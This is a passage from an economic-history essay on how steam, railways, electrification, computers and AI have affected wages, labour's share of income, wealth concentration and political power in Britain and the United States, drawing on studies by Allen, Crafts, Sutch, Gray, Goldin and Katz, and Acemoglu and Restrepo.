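Ricardo wrote about wages and employment but said little about who held power. The historian E. P. Thompson focused on power in *The Making of the English Working Class*, published in the 1960s. Weavers who had set their own hours at home worked long shifts under close watch in the factories, and the law stopped them from bargaining together for better terms. Acemoglu and Johnson draw on both writers in the institutions view, taking its emphasis on the demand for labour from Ricardo and on bargaining power from Thompson.

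The factory workers are a better test of Thompson's argument than the hand weavers, because the mills needed them to run the new looms. Their real wages grew little between 1806 and 1835, although the looms became almost three times as fast. This fits Thompson's view that they were too weak to demand more. But the price of cloth fell as power looms spread, so some of the gain went to customers rather than mill owners, as the diffusion view predicts.

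### Engels' pause

The weavers were a small part of the workforce, and other workers might have done well while the weavers suffered. Allen (2009) argued that British workers in general did badly for two generations. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. Allen called the first period *Engels' pause*, also the title of his paper, after Friedrich Engels, who wrote in the 1840s that industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners.

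His explanation depends on who saved. It has four steps:

1. New technology increased the demand for capital. Businesses could not easily use more workers in place of machines and buildings, and each new factory job also required housing and roads in a growing town.
2. Capital was scarce, so the rate of profit rose from about 10 percent a year in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth.
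3. Capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits and landlords about a seventh of their rents, while workers on average saved nothing. Higher profits therefore paid for more investment, which rose from about 6 percent of national output in 1760 to 11 percent in the 1830s.
4. By about 1850 there was enough capital to match the new technology, and wages began to rise with output.

Allen's model is a problem for the institutions view because it reproduces the turn in wages without any unions or reforms. But Allen set up the model using the shares of income that went to labour, capital and land in 1770 and 1860, so its real successes are the timing of the changes between those dates and the broad pattern afterwards. The model also leaves out unions, so it can't show that they had no effect.

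When Allen ran the model without population growth, the pause disappeared. Fewer new workers needed equipment and housing, so income did not have to shift towards the people who saved. *Considering the Counterfactual* (2021) used a different model and also found that sudden population growth was largely responsible for the slow rise in wages. Much of the slow wage growth that accompanied the new machines may therefore have been due to the population boom.

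Economic historians also disagree about the wages themselves. Estimates of the rise in real wages between 1780 and 1840 include:

- 12 percent, from Charles Feinstein, the series that Allen quotes for the pause
- 18 percent, from Feinstein's money wages and Allen's own price index
- 35 percent, from Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf
- 46.5 percent, from Gregory Clark

Clark's figure shows no pause. Much of the difference comes from how each historian measures prices and working time. For example, we can't tell from a day wage how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf avoid this problem by using payments to workers hired for a whole year, and conclude that the older method understates incomes during the Industrial Revolution. Allen replies that Clark's price index is better than Feinstein's in some places and worse in others, and that a smaller pause remains even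 with Clark's index. Crafts sees no good reason to prefer either of the higher series.

Crafts instead keeps Allen's wages and challenges the conclusion about labour's share, using newer estimates of national output and a different measure of prices. To see why the measure of prices matters, suppose a mill worker's weekly pay rises from 100 pence to 110, while food and rent also rise by 10 percent. Her wage buys no more than before. Meanwhile the price of the mill's cloth falls from 10 pence a yard to 8, so the mill must sell almost 14 yards to pay her, up from 10. Measured in cloth, her wage has risen by more than a third. Living standards depend on what wages can buy, but labour's share of income depends on wages measured in what workers produce. British workers were in roughly this position, because cotton cloth and other exports became much cheaper relative to the goods workers bought.

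By 1840, on Crafts's figures, output per worker was 44 percent higher than in 1770. Wages had risen by 27 percent measured in what workers bought and by 40 percent measured in what they produced. The two historians' estimates of who received the national income differ sharply after 1800:

| Year | Labour, Allen | Labour, Crafts | Profits, Allen | Profits, Crafts | Land rents, Crafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
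| 1770 | 56.5 | 61.0 | 21.8 | 17.2 | 21.8 |
| 1800 | 55.8 | 55.8 | 25.9 | 25.9 | 18.3 |
| 1830 | 49.9 | 60.7 | 35.0 | 24.2 | 15.1 |
| 1860 | 44.4 | 60.2 | 47.1 | 31.3 | 8.5 |

*Percent of British national income. Source: Crafts, who also reports Allen's estimates.*

Crafts is more convincing on labour's share. He had output figures that did not exist in 2009, and his result is close to a separate estimate of 57.8 percent for 1856. In his account, the gain in profits matched a loss in land rents, so income moved to the new rich from the old rich rather than from the poor. Workers' standard of living still rose by only about 12 percent in the fifty years to 1820. Crafts calls even that a good outcome, because in earlier centuries such fast population growth would have cut wages by about a quarter.

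Crafts rejects the Industrial Revolution as a template for harm by machines partly because growth was slow. Output per worker grew by less than 0.4 percent a year between 1770 and 1830, so there was little for owners to capture. He accepts that mechanisation devastated some workers, especially weavers, but he also finds new kinds of work. The lower-middle-class share of families rose from 8.6 percent in 1798 to 15.4 percent in 1846. His argument removes a frightening precedent for AI, but it is not grounds for reassurance. If AI raises productivity much faster than early machines did, we can learn little from Britain before 1830 about how people would divide the gains.

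### British fortunes before and after steam

In a 2000 survey of three centuries of evidence, the economic historian Peter Lindert judged that British inequality most likely rose between 1740 and 1810. Steam's effects came too late to have started this rise, though they could have added to it later.

Lindert estimates that the richest 1 percent in England and Wales held about 44 percent of all wealth in 1740, 55 percent in 1810, 61 percent in 1875 and 69 percent just before the First World War. Their share was already more than half before steam was widespread, and it kept rising throughout the steam age. For most of the period, the estimates are based on samples of probate records, the legal papers that list a dead person's property. Because the estimates cover few dates and the sources change between some of them, the exact speed of each rise is uncertain.

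Crafts's figures for profits support the early timing. The profit share of national income rose by almost nine percentage points between 1770 and 1800, when steam was still contributing almost nothing to growth. It then fell slightly, before rising another seven points between 1830 and 1860. Steam and railways could have helped cause the second rise but not the first. The second rise is also less certain, because the profit share was no higher in 1850 than in 1830.

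Water-powered machinery made some of the early industrial fortunes. Richard Arkwright became immensely rich from spinning, while Crompton, whose spinning mule was at least as important as Arkwright's machinery, died poor. Acemoglu and Johnson explain that the cotton industry was highly competitive and big profits went to those who could win market share and defend their patents.

*How rich were the rich?* (Milanovic 2024) offers evidence against Lindert's timing, using social tables, which list a country's social classes with their size and average income. In England the richest 1 percent received 10.9 percent of all income in 1759, 8.9 percent in 1801 and 32.0 percent in 1867. If these figures are right, the large rise in the top share came in the age of steam and railways. But the tables for 1759 and 1801 divide the population into 56 and 44 groups and the one for 1867 into only 14, and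 Milanovic warns that fewer groups generally make an estimate less precise. Income can also move differently from wealth. Milanovic's Gini coefficient, a broader measure of income inequality (0 if everyone has the same income, 100 if one person has it all), rose from 45.9 in 1759 to 51.5 in 1801 and 56.9 in 1867. Overall income inequality was therefore already growing in Lindert's period, even though the share of the very top was not. Still, the jump to 32 percent is large enough that steam and railways remain plausible causes of a later rise.

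British real wages more than doubled between 1840 and 1900, which improved people's lives, but most people still owned almost nothing at the end of the century. Cummins (2021), in *Where Is the Middle Class?*, analysed every English death and probate record from 1892 to 1992. In the 1890s only about one in ten people who died left enough to require probate, although the threshold was just £10 in 1900. The richest 1 percent of individuals held 73 percent of wealth in 1892. Probate records leave out some property, including many family trusts, and they cover the dead, who are older on average than the living. Still, separate estimates from tax records closely match the top shares.

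### The American railway age

The United States has worse early records, and the best-known estimates based on them have serious faults. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, the economist Thomas Piketty estimated that the richest 1 percent of American households owned 25 percent of wealth in 1810, 32 percent in 1870 and 45 percent in 1910. Sutch tried to reproduce these numbers in *The One Percent across Two Centuries* and found that almost nothing in the nineteenth-century series was reliable.

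Piketty had no data for 1810, so he drew a straight line between an estimate for the 1770s and an adjusted one for 1860. This method does not account for the Revolutionary War, the departure of many wealthy loyalists, a shipping boom or a trade embargo. For 1870 he relied on the historian Lee Soltow, who had sampled the census by cranking a microfilm reader and recording whichever man's name stopped at a mark on the glass. Soltow estimated that the richest 1 percent of men held 27 percent of wealth. Piketty multiplied that share by 1.2, a ratio based on data from 1962, to convert it from individuals to households.

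Sutch shows that this adjustment went in the wrong direction. Fewer than 2 percent of wives reported any wealth of their own in 1870, so wealth looks more concentrated when adults are counted separately than when households are counted. In a random sample of more than 75,000 households from the 1870 census, Sutch found that the richest 1 percent of adults owned 39.8 percent of wealth, while the richest 1 percent of households owned 27.8 percent. The right multiplier for converting the share for all adults into a household share was therefore 0.7.

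For the twentieth century, Sutch uses figures from the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who estimated people's wealth from the income on their tax returns. They put the share of wealth held by the richest 1 percent of households at 44.0 percent in 1913. The corrected rise across the main decades of railway building is therefore about 16 percentage points, compared with Piketty's 13. Sutch's criticism undermines the evidence for the Gilded Age, but his corrected figures suggest a slightly larger rise.

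The new figures have weaknesses too. The 1870 figure comes from what people told a census-taker and the 1913 figure from tax returns, and Sutch has no observations in between. The end of slavery also complicates the 1870 figure, because millions of newly freed people had had only five years to acquire property. But among households headed by someone born in the North, the top share was 26.7 percent, so the South does not distort the national figure much.

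The timing before 1870 also makes it hard to attribute the rise in American wealth concentration to railways. Alice Hanson Jones, cited by Sutch, estimated that the richest 1 percent held about 16.5 percent of wealth in 1774. Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson suggested that the steepest increases in concentration before the Civil War came between the 1820s and the late 1840s. The first American railways opened around 1830, and the country had only about 9,000 miles of track in 1850, compared with more than 160,000 in 1890. Railways may have contributed to the later rise, but by then steel, oil, large-scale manufacturing and fast-growing cities were also creating fortunes.

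### Railway fortunes and farmland

The great railway fortunes were too few to explain the rise in the top share. Cornelius Vanderbilt, who made his first fortune in steamships and a larger one in railways, left about 100 million dollars when he died in 1877, and his son William had roughly doubled it by 1885. The 1890 census put the nation's wealth at about 65 billion dollars, and 16 percent of that is more than 10 billion, about fifty times William's fortune. The richest 1 percent were well over 100,000 households, including merchants, manufacturers, urban landlords and holders of railway shares and bonds. Railways may have enriched many of them, but we cannot tell by how much from a few famous fortunes.

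Railways also made farmland more valuable. Suppose a farm grows 1,000 bushels of wheat a year at a cost of 50 cents each, and wheat sells for a dollar a bushel in the city. If it costs 40 cents a bushel to get the wheat there by wagon and river, the farm's profit is 100 dollars a year. A railway that carries it for 10 cents a bushel raises the profit to 400 dollars. Buyers will then pay much more for the land, so the existing owner gains.

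Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck measured this effect across the United States in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (2016). Comparing counties that had a railway with counties that did not would have misled them, because a line through one county also changes the routes and markets open to its neighbours. They therefore calculated each county's "market access". They first mapped the railways, rivers, canals and wagon routes and found the cheapest way to send goods between every pair of counties. They then added up the populations a county could reach, counting distant or expensive markets for less:

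Market access = the sum, over all other counties, of population ÷ (trade cost)^θ

Trade cost here is the price of a good on delivery divided by its price at the farm. The exponent θ (theta) sets how sharply trade falls as transport gets more expensive, and its estimated value is about 8. If a new railway line cuts the trade cost to a city from 1.5 to 1.2, the city counts for about six times as much as before.

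Donaldson and Hornbeck then compared changes in market access with changes in farmland values in the same counties between 1870 and 1890. A 10 percent rise in market access went with a rise of about 5 percent in land values. Railway companies might have built towards places with good prospects, so the two also looked at changes in market access that came from lines built far away, which a county's own prospects were unlikely to have attracted. The relationship held for these changes too.

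Finally they removed every railway from the 1890 map and recalculated the cheapest routes using only water and wagons. They estimated that the total value of farmland would have fallen by 60 percent, equivalent to an annual loss of about 3.2 percent of national output. New canals could have made up only a small part of this loss. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel had reached a slightly lower figure, 2.7 percent, with a simpler method, by calculating how much more it would have cost to ship the same farm goods by water and wagon.

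A gain of 3.2 percent on a national output of about 12 billion dollars is nearly 400 million a year, about twice William Vanderbilt's whole fortune. These gains reached far more people than the great railway fortunes did, since owners rather than tenants ran more than 70 percent of American farms in 1890. But tenants could face higher rents once the railway came, and farm labourers owned no land to sell. The federal government granted the railway companies some 130 million acres, so the companies also profited as landowners.

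The estimate covers farmland and does not show what happened to wages. In Donaldson and Hornbeck's model, workers move until they are equally well off everywhere, so a county's advantage raises the price of its land. Donaldson and Hornbeck also did not measure how the gains were divided between rich and poor landowners. The railway could have made a family that owned a farm in Iowa much richer while the family's share of American wealth shrank, if city fortunes were growing faster.

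## Wages and wealth under electrification and computing

American wages became much more equal after electricity had spread through the economy, then much less equal as computers spread. According to *The Great Compression* (Goldin and Margo, 1992), a man at the 90th percentile of male wages earned about 4.3 times as much as a man at the 10th percentile in 1940. That ratio fell to 2.9 by 1950 and was back to its 1940 level by the late 1980s. Studies of individual jobs find that electric motors and computers changed the demand for skills in rather similar ways, so the technologies alone may not explain the opposite wage trends.

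### Electric motors and the demand for skill

Factory owners who gave each machine its own motor could rearrange the whole building, and they then needed different workers. Without long shafts and belts to oil and repair, they needed fewer maintenance workers. Overhead electric cranes lifted loads that labourers used to carry. Owners could also build much larger plants, because the capacity of a single steam engine no longer limited them. Skilled craftsmen in the old workshops often knew how to make a whole product, while operatives in the new plants each repeated one step and needed less training. The new plants also employed more clerks and managers to keep track of orders, stocks and pay.

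Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, measured these changes. A 1949 government dictionary of occupations rated how much each job depended on strength, dexterity, clerical accuracy and managing people. Gray matched the ratings to the American censuses of 1880 to 1940 to calculate the mix of tasks in each state's factories. States electrified at different speeds, so Gray could check whether the mix changed more where electricity spread faster.

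Electrification raised the demand for clerical, numerical, planning and people skills relative to manual work. It reduced the demand for dexterity, the speciality of skilled workers in the middle of the range. Gray calls this a "hollowing out" and compares it to the effect of computers. According to the slides for an earlier version, Gray (2012), the average factory worker in a state such as Illinois had the skills of a craftsman in 1880 and those of an operative in 1940.

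States with a particular mix of skills might have electrified early, which would have produced the same pattern. Gray therefore used a natural experiment based on cheap hydroelectric power, which depends on rainfall and the steepness of rivers. As an alternative, Gray used the dates when states began to regulate electricity companies, since regulation tended to lower prices. Both methods confirmed the result. There is also some evidence about what owners intended. The motor maker Crocker-Wheeler reported in 1901 that many factories had bought motors to save 20 to 60 percent of their coal bills and only later discovered the other savings. So the loss of craft work looks more like a side effect than a plan, which is a small point against the institutions view's claim that owners choose machines with their own interests in mind. (Saving coal was in their interests too, of course.)

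Gray's study covers factories, but electricity also drew people out of farming. In *Does Electricity Drive Structural Transformation?* (2020), Gaggl, Gray and colleagues compared American counties between 1910 and 1940. They too used a natural experiment, in which new high-voltage lines brought cheap power to counties near good dam sites. The table compares the actual changes in men's work with the part that Gaggl and colleagues attribute to electrification.

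| Share of working men | Total change, 1910–40 | Due to electrification |
|---|---|---|
| Operatives | +6.5 | +3.5 |
| Farmers | −11.3 | −2.9 |
| All manufacturing | +7.2 | +2.5 |
| All agriculture | −15.3 | −3.7 |

*Percentage points. Source: Gaggl and colleagues.*

Electricity explains more than half of the growth in operatives' jobs and about a quarter of the decline in farming. Most of the effect came from counties that were still rural in 1910. An operative's job was often a step up for a farmer's son, because it paid more than farm work and required no long apprenticeship, but it was a step down for a craftsman's son. Gray finds that electricity also accounted for about half of the rise in the share of women in paid work up to 1940, though Gaggl and colleagues cite an estimate of one third for 1880 to 1960.

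Employment did not always grow when productivity did. *Powering Up productivity*, which also uses distance from early hydroelectric plants, finds fast and lasting gains in output per worker between 1890 and 1940. This contradicts the usual story that factories waited decades for the benefits of electricity. The effects depended on market structure, and in some industries output per worker rose without any growth in employment.

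Electrification was more clearly favourable to workers in Sweden. *Like moths to a flame* (Jayes 2025) finds that early electrification there strongly reduced inequality, although a review of historical studies in the same thesis concludes that displaced workers often faced a long and costly adjustment. Strikes also became more common in Sweden as electricity spread, so electrification may not explain all of the fall in inequality.

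### The narrowing of wages in the 1940s

If electricity created many jobs that were easy to learn, it might explain why American wages became more equal. Gray suggests a connection, noting that the results fit the shrinking pay gaps within manufacturing up to 1950. But there are three problems with giving electricity most of the credit.

One reason to doubt that electrification reduced wage inequality is the timing. Factories had installed most of their motors by 1929, and manufacturing productivity grew fastest in the 1920s. *Top Earners and the Great Compression* (Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco, 2024) uses tax records to estimate the share of all wages that went to the best-paid workers. Between 1918 and 1939, the top 1 percent received between 8 and 10 percent of wages, and the next 4 percent between 10 and 12 percent. Neither share was in long-run decline during those years. The fall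 came during the Second World War. A technology can take time to affect wages, but it would be strange for the effect not to show for twenty years and then to appear within five.

Pay gaps also narrowed among people who did the same work. In an earlier version of their paper, Goldin and Margo (1991) report that gaps shrank both between and within regions, occupations, levels of schooling and levels of experience. For example, the wages of machinists of the same age and education became more alike. Electricity changed the mix of jobs, which could narrow the gap between machinists' and clerks' wages, but it is harder to see why it would narrow the gaps among machinists.

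The third problem is that, on Gaggl and colleagues' figures, electrification moved only 3% to 4% of men into operatives' jobs over thirty years. By drawing people off farms, this shift could have made labour scarcer and raised wages at the bottom, but it could hardly have cut the ratio between high and low wages by a third in ten years.

Goldin and Margo attribute some of the narrowing to the war and the National War Labor Board, which controlled pay. They attribute much of the rest to a rapid rise in demand for unskilled labour at a time when the number of educated workers was growing fast. They also found that the narrowing in the 1940s did more than reverse a widening of pay gaps during the Great Depression. Electrified mass production may have helped create the wartime demand for unskilled workers, so electricity probably contributed a little to the narrowing, and perhaps more to the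 slower decline in factory pay gaps before the war. Unions and taxes also changed greatly during the 1940s.

Part of the measured narrowing came from a change in who counted as a wage earner. Artola Blanco and Gómez-Blanco point out that the tax on corporations rose sharply from 1938, so many businesses became partnerships. A well-paid manager who became a partner no longer counted as a wage earner, even if his income was the same. They estimate that earlier work overstated the fall in inequality during the 1940s by about 30 percent. Most of the real narrowing came from large wage increases at the bottom. The figures also measure money wages, and *A Real Great Compression* raises the possibility that prices rose at different rates for different households in a decade of high inflation.

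Schooling looks more important over a longer period. In *The Returns to Skill in the United States Across the Twentieth Century*, Goldin and Katz (1999) show that wage gaps had already narrowed at other times before 1940, particularly around the First World War. The pay advantage from an extra year of education was smaller in 1939 than in 1914, and they think the rapid growth of high schools from the 1910s is part of the reason.

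Schools can offset a technology's effect on wage inequality by training more people in the skills it requires. Suppose the firms in a city want 1,000 clerks, but only 700 people there can type and keep accounts. The firms outbid one another, and clerks end up earning twice as much as labourers. Twenty years later the firms want 1,500 clerks, but the high schools have raised the number of qualified people to 1,600. Demand for clerks has grown by half, but supply has more than doubled, so their wage advantage over labourers shrinks. Something like this seems to have happened under electrification, so Gray's finding that electricity raised the demand for office skills is compatible with falling inequality.

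### Computers and routine tasks

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, a 2003 paper by the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, describes how computers changed the demand for skills. A conventional computer follows explicit instructions, so it can take over a task only if a programmer can write down every step. Economists call such tasks routine, and they include calculating a payroll, filing records and sorting parts on an assembly line.

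Other tasks were hard to program because nobody could write down all the rules for persuading a customer, diagnosing an illness or managing a team. Computers made people who did such work more productive, because they could calculate and find information more easily. Cleaning an office and driving a lorry were also hard to program, but a computer did little to make a cleaner more productive. Autor, Levy and Murnane estimated that these effects could explain 60 percent of the growth in demand for college graduates, relative to other workers, between 1970 and 1998. Almost half of this came from changes within occupations. Secretaries, for example, did much less typing in 1998 than in 1970.

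Many of the routine jobs that computers replaced paid middling wages. Brynjolfsson and Unger (2023), in *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe the result as a polarised workforce. Electrification had removed skilled jobs from the middle of factory work, but the overall economy kept moving towards more skilled occupations. Since the late 1980s, the middle has shrunk across the whole economy, so a displaced typist without a degree was more likely to end up in a low-paid service job.

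Schools also did less to offset the effect. In *Long run changes in US wage structure*, Goldin and Katz argue that demand for educated workers did not grow unusually fast after 1980. Their pay advantage widened because their supply grew more slowly, as Americans born since about 1950 made much smaller gains in schooling over their parents than earlier generations had. Immigration of less educated workers explains only a small part of the slowdown. If they are right, computers could have raised inequality much less had they arrived in the America of 1920, and electricity might have raised it if high schools had stopped growing.

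Generative AI does not fit this account of routine tasks well, because nobody has to write down the steps for it. It can draft text and make images, which economists used to consider safe from automation. Brynjolfsson and Unger think this could drive down wages across many more occupations. But it could also narrow pay gaps, at least between workers in the same job. They cite a study of 5,000 customer-service workers in which an AI assistant raised productivity most among the newest and least skilled. Ordinary computers tended to help workers who were already well paid, but AI may not benefit the same people.

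### How much of the inequality came from automation

Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure automation's effect on American pay in a 2022 paper, *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. Their method runs as follows:

1. Divide workers into 500 groups by sex, age, education, race and whether they were born in the United States.
2. Find out which industries automated most. They inferred this from falls in labour's share of each industry's income, especially falls that went with the use of robots, specialised machinery and software.
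3. Give each group a score for "task displacement", meaning the share of its work that machines took over. A group scores high if many of its members had routine jobs in those industries.
4. Compare the scores with the growth of each group's average wage between 1980 and 2016.

Suppose one group of men without degrees worked mostly in car factories, which bought robots, and another worked mostly in construction, which automated little. Both groups faced the same national slowdown in schooling, so if the car workers' wages grew more slowly, automation is a likely reason. Acemoglu and Restrepo found this pattern across the 500 groups and concluded that task displacement accounted for 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the wage structure.

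Step 2 is the most open to criticism, because labour's share of an industry's income can also fall when firms raise prices, move work abroad or defeat a union. Labour shares that had been stable did fall between 1980 and 2020 in manufacturing, retail and wholesale (IEA 2025, slides of a lecture to the International Economic Association), but the cause is harder to establish. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result held when they added measures of market power and union decline to their comparison. Those measures are rough, though, and their estimate of automation's effect would include the effects of any unmeasured change that hit the same industries at the same time. The lower end of their range therefore seems safer.

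Their estimate also covers only differences between the average wages of groups, so it leaves out inequality within each group, the highest salaries and all income from property. Third Bit's version, that automation caused about half of the rise in income inequality, is therefore too broad. A comparison between groups can show only relative losses. If machines had raised everyone's pay by 10 percent, the comparison would not have shown it, so Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use a theoretical model to estimate the overall effect.

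Goldin and Katz's explanation partly competes with this one, since both are meant to explain the same pay gap between graduates and others. A shortage of graduates explains why their pay rose, but it does not easily explain why American men who had not finished high school earned about 15 percent less, after inflation, than similar men had in 1980, whereas displacement does. The two accounts can both be partly right, with automation pushing down wages in some occupations while too few people qualified for the better-paid ones.

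### Very large firms

A technology can change the share of a firm's income that goes to wages, as well as the wages themselves. In a 2020 paper, *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, Autor and colleagues proposed that a few highly productive companies had taken over a growing part of each industry. These superstar firms make more with fewer workers, so a smaller share of their income goes to wages.

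Suppose an ordinary firm pays out 70 percent of its income in wages and a superstar firm pays out 40 percent. If ordinary firms have nine tenths of the industry's income, the share of that income paid in wages is 67 percent. If the superstar grows until it has half, this labour share falls to 55 percent, even though no firm has cut anyone's wages. In American census data from 1982 onwards, Autor and colleagues found that the labour share fell most in the industries where sales became most concentrated. Most of the fall came from the growth of firms that already had low labour shares rather than from changes at the typical firm.

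Large American firms were growing in importance long before they had computers. Kwon, Ma and Zimmermann (2024), in *100 Years of Rising Corporate Concentration*, collected tax statistics on companies from 1918 to 2018. The share of all corporate assets owned by the largest 1 percent of corporations has risen from 70 percent in the early 1930s to 97 percent now, and the share owned by the largest 0.1 percent from 47 to 88 percent. Other records suggest that the hundred largest manufacturers held about 20 percent of manufacturing assets in 1909 and more than 50 percent by the 1970s. Computing may have added to this concentration, because a retailer can write software to manage its stock once and use it in all its shops, which favours larger chains.

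Concentration rose most in manufacturing and mining before the 1970s, and most in services, retail and wholesale afterwards. In the 2021 version of their paper, Kwon and colleagues found that concentration tended to rise when and where firms invested heavily in research and information technology. So computing was probably a new cause of a trend that had already begun. Mass production had favoured big manufacturers, and computers then let shops and service companies grow in a similar way.

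This history weakens the case for a link between large firms and inequality. Between 1940 and 1950, wages became much more equal while big companies grew more important. The share of wealth held by the richest Americans also fell from 1929 to 1978, according to Saez and Zucman, while corporations became more concentrated through most of those years. A large company can have many shareholders and a strong union, and both affect who benefits from its size.

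Large firms also don't necessarily face less competition. If a national chain opens a supermarket in a town that had only one, its share of national sales rises, but the town's shoppers have more choice. Kwon and colleagues make no claim about market power, and they find no long-run rise in profits as a share of sales. That finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that monopoly increased as firms grew over the century, though it doesn't rule out monopoly in particular industries.

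### The labour share and top fortunes in 2026

For decades after the Second World War, the American labour share stayed between 60 and 65 percent. It began to fall in 2001, as Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a speech covered by EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low, Fed's Barr says* (2026). *A new low for American workers*, from the newsletter Popular Information, puts the share at 63.9 percent in early 2000 and 53.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter it fell to 52.8 percent, the lowest level in a series that goes back to 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, 2026).

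The labour share of the business sector kept falling in the third quarter, at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, or roughly 0.4 of a percentage point in three months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Sector* (2026). The Commerce Department's measure covers the whole economy and counts pay and benefits as a share of all domestic income. It was 49.6 percent in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). By this measure, 2026 is likely to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of domestic income.

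This decline began two decades before firms adopted generative AI, so AI cannot have started it, though AI may be adding to it. The economist Paul Krugman argues in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* (October 2026) that AI does so by redirecting investment. Data centres cost a great deal and employ very few people, so when investors put money into them instead of houses and factories, wages and the demand for labour grow more slowly. Krugman does not expect mass unemployment, and his mechanism would work even if AI never replaced any workers. But it depends on the boom continuing, and some of the demand for labour would return if investors went back to building houses.

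Inflation probably explains part of the latest drop in the labour share, which equals the cost of labour per unit of output divided by the price of that output. Labour costs per unit rose by 1.4 percent over the year to the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), but the labour share fell, so firms' prices must have risen by more than 1.4 percent. Hourly pay, after inflation, was 0.1 percent lower than a year earlier. Prices can rise faster than wages for a few quarters without any new technology, but a decline of eleven percentage points since 2000 needs a longer-lasting cause.

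Wealth has also become more concentrated. The richest 1 percent of American households held 31.7 percent of the country's wealth in the third quarter of 2025, up from 30.8 percent a year earlier, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) reports that this was the highest share since the Second World War and nearly as much as the bottom 90 percent owned combined. By early 2026 the richest 1 percent had 55.0 trillion dollars, according to the Federal Reserve, about 10 percent more than a year before. The richest 0.1 percent held 25.1 trillion of that.

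The current figure for the top share is well below the 44 percent of 1913, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 1913 figure comes from Saez and Zucman's tax-based method, while the Federal Reserve combines household surveys with national balance sheets. The choice of method makes a large difference. Saez and Zucman estimated in 2016 that the richest 0.1 percent held 22 percent of wealth in 2012, up from 7 percent in 1978 and nearly as much as in 1929. The Federal Reserve's figures for 2025 imply only about 14 percent. Both sources show a rise in recent decades, but we can't use them together to determine how close the United States is to the concentration of a century ago.

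The recent rise comes more from share prices than from wages. Bloomberg Government names three years of stock market gains as the main cause, and CBS News attributes much of last year's gain to investment in AI. Rich households keep more of their wealth in shares, so they gain most when investors expect AI companies to make large profits, and would lose most if those profits didn't materialize.

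## How new technologies shifted political power

The owners of a new technology can spend money on politics, but other people can gain political power at the same time. By Lindert's estimates, the richest 1 percent's share of wealth in England and Wales grew through the nineteenth century. Over the same period, Parliament extended the vote from a small minority of men to a majority. Railways helped both the powerful and their opponents. Promoters lobbied for new lines, governments sent soldiers and officials by train, and movements that wanted to change those governments sent speakers the same way.

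### Railway interests in Parliament and Congress

In the 1840s a British company needed an Act of Parliament before it could build a railway. During the "railway mania", a boom in railway shares, more than 700 bills reached the House of Commons in two years, and about half of them passed. Many members of Parliament (MPs) owned railway shares or had voters who wanted a line through their town. To keep these interests out of the decision, the House divided the bills among committees of five MPs and barred members from judging any railway in which they had invested or which would cross their constituency. *Private Benefits, Public Vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2021) checked the membership of the committees and found no breaches of this rule.

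MPs could still trade favours. In 1846 Viscount Pollington, the MP for Pontefract, sat on the committee for a railway through Guildford. Guildford's MP, Ross Mangles, had several thousand pounds at stake in that railway, and he sat on the committee for a line that would serve Pontefract. Both committees approved the railways. No document proves that the two men made a deal, and vote trading is hard to study because such proof is usually missing.

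Esteves and Geisler Mesevage therefore looked for a pattern across all the committees:

1. They used shareholder lists and planned routes to work out which MPs had an interest in which railways.
2. They used committee lists to find out who judged each railway.
3. They combined the two to find every pair or trio of MPs who could have done one another a favour.
4. They tested whether an MP got more of his railways approved when his possible partners got more of theirs approved.

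Possible partners did tend to succeed or fail together. MPs had invested before they knew who would sit on which committee, so the opportunities to trade were close to accidental. Each opportunity produced an estimated average of 0.87 extra railways in 1845 and 0.55 in 1846. There were 42 opportunities in the first year and 67 in the second, which makes about 73 extra railways, or nearly a quarter of all those approved.

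Another explanation is that MPs both invested in and approved the best railways. The result held when Esteves and Geisler Mesevage accounted for the opinions that the Board of Trade's engineers had given on each project in 1845. Some MPs may have hidden their shares by holding them in other people's names, but that would make the estimate too low.

The cost to investors is less certain. Railways that could have won approval through vote trading had lower share prices than the others, which implies a loss of between a third of 1 percent and 1 percent of a year's national output. *Private benefits, public vices* (Esteves and Geisler Mesevage, 2018), an earlier summary of the research, puts the loss at 4 to 5 million pounds. However, the simple difference in prices could be due to chance, and only some of the models that adjust for other differences between the companies show a clear effect.

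Private interests captured part of the process, but shareholders were not the only winners. An MP who traded votes for a local railway line might have been doing what his voters wanted, and many of the losers were investors.

The American evidence comes from scandals rather than statistics. The promoters of the Union Pacific, which built part of the first transcontinental railway with the help of federal loans and land, also controlled Crédit Mobilier, a construction firm that charged the railway inflated prices. In 1867 and 1868 Oakes Ames, a congressman and one of the promoters, sold Crédit Mobilier shares to other members of Congress for much less than they were worth. A newspaper exposed the sales in 1872, and the House censured Ames and one other member.

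Owners also paid state legislators. In 1868 Cornelius Vanderbilt fought the directors of the Erie Railroad for control of the company, and agents for both sides took money to the New York legislature. The legislature eventually legalised the new shares that the directors had issued to keep Vanderbilt out. In 1883 a lawsuit in California made public hundreds of letters by Collis Huntington, a co-owner of the Central Pacific and Southern Pacific railroads. Some of the letters discussed the cost of getting bills through Congress.

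These cases show that railway owners paid politicians, but not how often the payments changed a law. Owners also sometimes wanted different laws, as in the fight over the Erie Railroad. Farmers had votes, and in the 1870s they persuaded several Midwestern states to control railway rates.

### School inspectors and soldiers

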